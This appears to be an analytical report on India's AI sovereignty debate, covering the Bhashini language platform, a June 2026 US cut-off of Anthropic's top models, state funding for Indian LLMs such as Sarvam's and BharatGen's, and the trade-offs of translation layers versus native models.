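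In the meantime, Singh wanted India to decide which chips to use and how to buy them, without conditions from suppliers. France's envoy Anne Bouverot then said that sovereignty meant "having a choice", and Singh agreed.

Nag's five layers start with data but leave out chips and data centres, while Singh's leave out data. This probably reflects their jobs, since Nag needs recordings of spoken Bodo and Singh needs to find GPUs for model builders. Because of Nag's omission, his layers can't show whether Bhashini is sovereign in Singh's sense.

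Judged by how freely it can choose suppliers, Bhashini does well on hosting, since it wanted to leave Microsoft and did. It has much less choice over chips, because its speech and language pipelines now run on Nvidia hardware and switching would require more re-engineering. If the United States restricted exports, existing GPUs would keep working. The larger risk, according to Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026), is losing future chips, updates and support. Bhashini's daily traffic grew by more than half between March and December, so difficulty buying new GPUs could become a problem fairly soon.

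### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer, including Americans (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

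The government cited national security. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the known examples were too minor to justify a recall.

Rakshit Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that India's government quickly asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find gaps in the country's AI strategy. The US government then assured India of continued access to advanced AI, according to the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). The US Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

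Accounts differ on whether India regained access to both models. In its letter, the department said it no longer required an export licence for "the Mythos or Fable models", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) says that Washington kept its restrictions on Mythos 5 for India. The letter is better evidence of the legal position. Indian organisations may still have lacked access in practice, because Anthropic limits who can use its Mythos models. In April, it gave an earlier version to roughly forty organisations, none of them Indian (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

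An Indian customer of an American lab therefore depends on two decisions, one by the company and one by the US government. Storing data in India protects against neither, because the company still controls the model. The episode is weaker evidence that India needs to replace every foreign model. The order affected two models for less than three weeks, and businesses using one of Anthropic's older models could carry on as before. The risk is greatest for services that need the best model and can't wait for access to be restored.

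Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's co-founder, called the ban a "good instigation" for more people to see the need for sovereignty, according to Business Today's *Don't confuse access with ownership* (2026). He has a point about access, but his company sells an alternative to foreign models. By November the government was considering asking critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to favour Indian models, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026).

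Nag does not appear to have commented publicly on the cut-off. He praised sovereign hosting four months before it, so those remarks were not a response. His platform, Bhashini, was safer than Anthropic's customers because it runs its translation models on Yotta's machines and doesn't need an American lab's permission for each request. That protection covers only the tasks those models can do. Krishnan of the IT ministry said that India's fallback models for checking critical software were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos".

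## How does Bhashini fit with the national models, and should the state pay for them?

Bhashini's translation models can turn a Tamil question about a pension into Hindi, but answering it takes a clerk or an LLM. The IndiaAI Mission is paying Indian teams to build LLMs, and Bhashini has helped some of them with data and distribution. But Bhashini can also translate for foreign LLMs that work poorly in Hindi or Tamil. That makes the Mission's spending harder to justify, because India has less need to build its own LLMs if translation can make foreign ones usable.

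### What the state has funded

Sarvam AI is a start-up that Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded in Bengaluru in 2023. The government values its support for the company at Rs 246.72 crore (about $28 million), including computing, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). The original plan, according to the Wadhwani Foundation, was to give Sarvam six months of GPU time to train one 70-billion-parameter model. Sarvam instead trained two models from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. It has released both under an open-source licence, as Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*

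Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs come to about 18 million GPU hours over six months. That is nearly twice the government's August total for all subsidised projects, so officials probably count the model builders' allocations separately.

The Mission awarded BharatGen, the consortium led by IIT Bombay, Rs 988.6 crore ($112 million), about two-thirds of a Rs 1,500 crore allocation, according to The Tribune's *India's Sovereign AI BharatGen Secures Rs. 988.6 Crore Under IndiaAI Mission*. The award is twice what Bhashini received for its first three years. Most of it seems to be computing, since *BharatGen tops Indian AI funding with Rs 9.88 billion government support* describes access to 13,642 GPUs for a year, worth about $100 million. Those GPUs are more than a third of the total the Mission offers. BharatGen also had Rs 235 crore in seed money from the Department of Science and Technology, which may be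 why reports disagree about its total funding.

BharatGen launched its main text model, Param2, on 16 February 2026. Param2 has 17 billion parameters and covers English and 22 Indian languages. It is a "mixture of experts", so only some of its parameters run for each token, which makes it cheaper to use. That month BharatGen's chief executive, Rishi Bal, said that developers had downloaded its models over a thousand times and that applications were at the pilot stage (Anzar and Shivam, 2026, *'This Isn't Day One Of AI; It Is Hour One'*). This is not much use for so much money, but BharatGen's mandate includes models of up to a trillion parameters, and it has not released any on that scale.

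Several more models came out in November 2026:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EKA-1 | Soket | not given | Reasoning, maths and code in English and 22 Indian languages |
| Dhīr | ZenteiQ | 2 billion and 5 billion | Answering questions from documents, including offline on phones |
| Chariot-1 | Chariot | not given | Text, plus speech in English and 10 Indian languages |
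| Patram 1.5 | BharatGen | 7 billion | Reading scanned and handwritten documents |

The details of EKA-1 and Dhīr come from IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026), those of Chariot-1 from IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), and those of Patram 1.5 from Faisal's *BharatGen's Patram 1.5 Is a 7B AI That Reads India's Documents* (2026).

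Sarvam has also announced 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models for companies that want to build their own models, according to ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). Its most ambitious project, a model with over a trillion parameters, was still in development in mid-November. Raghavan wants to use it for coding, cybersecurity and work on biomolecules, which he says small models can't do (Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026).

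### What Bhashini does for the model builders

In early 2024, Bhashini was helping three LLM projects with training data, according to Analytics India Magazine: Sarvam's OpenHathi, Tech Mahindra's Project Indus and BharatGPT. Two of these have since produced newer models. In a white paper for the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, Jain and Thakur describe an 8-billion-parameter, Hindi-first Project Indus and two small BharatGPT models. It is unclear how much of Bhashini's data went into Param2 or Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model.

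Bhashini also distributes finished models, including some from Sarvam. Digital India's notice lists these as "open-sourced Sarvam models", without specifying which ones. Government bodies that already use Bhashini should find them easier to try there than through a new supplier. But developers can get Sarvam's and BharatGen's models without Bhashini. Sarvam's own service handles 10 million requests a day from other software, according to Dhruvaraj. BharatGen publishes its models on AIKosh and on Hugging Face, another public repository.

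The model builders increasingly compete with Bhashini too. Sarvam's speech recognition covers all 22 scheduled languages, and its technology powers voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, the national identity system. BharatGen also makes speech recognition and synthesis models. The state is therefore paying for several systems that do similar jobs. The overlap could be useful if Bhashini compares them and offers the best one for each language, but wasteful if each team collects the same Hindi recordings.

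### A translation layer around an LLM

The handheld device that Bhashini and Current AI showed in February 2026 is the clearest example of Bhashini working with an LLM. The two teams built it in about six weeks. Its first application helps people with impaired vision ask about their surroundings. Current AI's lead engineer, Andrew Tergis, explained the process, which goes like this for a question in Hindi:

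1. The user presses a button and asks the question, and the device takes a photograph.
2. A speech recognition model turns the Hindi audio into Hindi text.
3. A translation model turns the Hindi text into English.
4. An LLM uses the English question and the photograph to write an answer in English.
5. The translation model turns the answer into Hindi.
6. A speech synthesis model reads it aloud.

Tergis and Bhashini's Shalindra Pal Singh tried questions in English and Hindi. When Tergis asked in English what was on the table, the device correctly listed Twix, Milky Way and KitKat wrappers. That was a good test of the LLM, but not of Bhashini's translation, because the question was in English. Digital Watch's transcript doesn't include a clear answer to either Hindi question.

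Neither engineer named the LLM. It has to accept images and fit on a small computer, so Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model is an unlikely candidate. Even at four bits per parameter, it would need more than 50 gigabytes of memory. Tergis said the team was working on letting people load any model, so the device may not depend on one LLM for long.

### Translation layer or native model?

The main advantage of a translation layer is that Bhashini only has to build it once per language. If it had good speech and translation models for Santali, a Santali speaker could use any LLM, including future ones. Without them, every LLM developer would have to find Santali text and train on it. A translation layer also makes it easy to change LLMs when a better one appears or a supplier withdraws the old one.

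The main drawback is that errors add up. Suppose that each model preserves the meaning 95 per cent of the time, and that mistakes at one step don't affect the chance of mistakes at the next. A spoken Hindi question then has to get through five runs of a model:

- **With translation:** 0.95⁵ = 77 per cent of answers arrive intact.
- **With an LLM that works directly in Hindi:** 0.95³ = 86 per cent, because the two translations disappear.

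The 95 per cent figure is invented. Real systems may do better, since LLMs can often work out what a garbled question meant, or worse, since a noisy recording can spoil every later step.

The comparison also assumes that both LLMs are equally good, which favours the native one. On these figures, two translations lose about 10 per cent of answers, so a native model would have to be at least 90 per cent as reliable in Hindi as its competitor is in English. That is demanding for a 17-billion-parameter model if the competitor is one of the best in the world.

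The target would be lower for Bodo. If each translation worked only 70 per cent of the time, a native model would need to be about half as reliable as the English one. But the shortage of Bodo text holds back both translation models and native LLMs.

Translation can also remove information that the LLM needs. Hindi has different words for a mother's brother (*mama*) and a father's younger brother (*chacha*), and a translation model may turn both into "uncle". A question about inheritance may then reach the LLM without showing which side of the family the uncle is on.

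A native model would keep the distinction, though it could still lack cultural knowledge. Shaastra gives the example of *hari ba subzi*, a dish well known to the Ho people of eastern India. An AI model suggested the user might have meant *hari bhari subzi* and gave a recipe for a vegetable stir-fry.

Native models can also be more efficient. Most Indian scripts are related, so the letters for "ka" in Hindi and Bengali look different but represent the same consonant. Chariot's IndicShift method maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters, so what a model learns from one language can help with another. IANS reports that this takes up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's method and improves performance in Indian languages by 5 to 8 per cent for the same amount of computing. These results are a good reason to train from scratch, because developers can't easily change how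 a finished model splits up text. They are a weaker argument against a translation layer, which avoids the problem by giving the LLM English text.

India can use different designs for different languages. Bhashini could send Hindi speech straight to a native LLM and keep using translation for Bodo. It already has some of Sarvam's models on its platform, so it could compare the two approaches for each language.

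### Should taxpayers fund base models?

Nandan Nilekani, the co-founder of Infosys and architect of Aadhaar, is the best-known critic of building foundation models. He wants India to become "the AI use-case capital of the world" instead. In August 2026 he argued that infrastructure, including larger models and more chips, "eventually gets commoditised" and the value then moves to applications (IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution*, 2026). In October he said AI would not be a winner-take-all technology (IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered*, 2026).

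Nilekani made both speeches after the June cut-off, which does not seem to have changed his mind. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) had suggested that the cut-off strengthened the other side, represented by Raghavan's warning of "technological colonisation". Nilekani is not against Indian models in general, and his philanthropy helps fund AI4Bharat, which builds open language models and works with Bhashini.

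The Wadhwani Foundation objects more specifically to public funding. It argues that base models are expensive and go out of date within months, so companies should take that risk. It wants the state to fund datasets, computing and policies that help developers adapt open models. But the foundation also praises Param 1, which BharatGen trained from scratch, as an ideal use of public money. Param 1 has only 2.9 billion parameters, so the foundation seems to object to competing on size. A publicly funded trillion-parameter model would be much harder to reconcile with its advice.

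Naveen Ashish and Jaijit Bhattacharya replied to Nilekani in *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models* (Outlook Business), arguing that newer techniques have made LLMs much cheaper to build. Some of the techniques they cite do make training more efficient. Others, such as pruning a large model or using it to teach a smaller one, only work once someone has built the large model. These support Nilekani's preference for adapting existing models at least as well as they support building from scratch.

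S. Krishnan of the IT ministry accepts part of Nilekani's case. In NDTV's *No More Borrowed AI, India Needs Independent Models With "Kill Switch"*, he calls the early advice to use open models and focus on applications "fairly sound". But after consulting experts, the government decided that India needed to be able to build its own models in some areas. He says these need not be very large. The reporter also writes, without quoting Krishnan, that translation layers alone are not enough.

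Krishnan's best-known argument is that India should not let "somebody else" hold the kill switch. This is a strong objection to relying on models that foreign companies run on their own servers, but a weaker one to using open models, because a foreign developer can't switch off a copy that India has already downloaded.

Sarvam itself now sells access to such models through Token Factory, a service it launched in November that runs AI models on GPUs in India. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* that six of the service's eight models were Chinese and only one was Sarvam's own. Critics complained that public money was subsidising Chinese models. Bordoloi partly agrees, but thinks the income could help Sarvam survive while it builds better ones. The complaint would be stronger with evidence that Token Factory uses subsidised GPUs. Sarvam has raised about $349 million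 privately, roughly twelve times the value of its public support.

But downloading a model doesn't guarantee access to the next version. Bal adds that users need to know what went into a model and be able to fix it. They can retrain an open model to some extent, but often can't see the data behind it. If foreign developers stopped releasing their best models, India would need people who knew how to train a replacement. The need for that experience, which India can't get by building applications alone, is a better reason for public funding than the kill switch.

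Padmanabhan (2026), in *‘Price dumping of AI into India’*, reports that Bal also accuses foreign companies of "price dumping". He fears that free or very cheap services will ruin Indian developers before they can grow. The prices are low. Dhruvaraj cites estimates that ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India in May 2026 and that Indians spent about Rs 112.8 crore on it that quarter, which is little more than one rupee per user per month.

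Bal concedes that cheap AI raises productivity in the short term, so restricting it would hurt Indian businesses now for an uncertain benefit later. Subsidising BharatGen avoids that harm, but it won't win over users who are happy with ChatGPT. Sarvam plans to compete by pricing its trillion-parameter model at a fifth of what global rivals charge, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*.

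Bal and Raghavan both compare sending user data abroad to colonial India exporting cotton and buying back cloth. Running a foreign open model in India would also keep that data in the country, so their comparison mainly supports Indian hosting.

The two sides disagree less about small models than their rhetoric suggests. Krishnan wants models for niche areas, and the Wadhwani Foundation likes Param 1. Even the brokerage Bernstein, which urged India to build its own base models after the June cut-off, suggested specialising in fields such as healthcare and defence (IANS's *India Urged to Build Indigenous AI Models to Avoid Dependence*, 2026). Public funding for modest models and training researchers is fairly easy to defend. Funding a trillion-parameter model is much riskier for the state, especially now that private investors are backing Sarvam's.

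### Where Nag fits in

Nag does not appear to have said whether the state should pay for base models. Both sides of that debate could support his emphasis on data, since the Wadhwani Foundation wants the government to publish more datasets and Krishnan complains that existing models lack Indian-language data.

Some of Nag's remarks sound like Nilekani's. When Business Today asked in December 2024 whether India could lead in AI, Nag pointed to its record of using technology at scale, including digital payments, tax filing and vaccine distribution, but he was not choosing between applications and base models. His early-2024 offer to help LLM builders doesn't show whether he thinks the state should fund them, because he made it to anyone serving the Indian market, regardless of who was paying.

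In February 2026, Nag listed four priorities for Bhashini: covering more languages, improving the models for each one, working offline, and fitting on smaller devices. Bhashini could pursue all four with an Indian LLM or a foreign one. A very good native LLM would reduce the need for Bhashini's translation layer, but people would still need it to translate websites and conversations with clerks.
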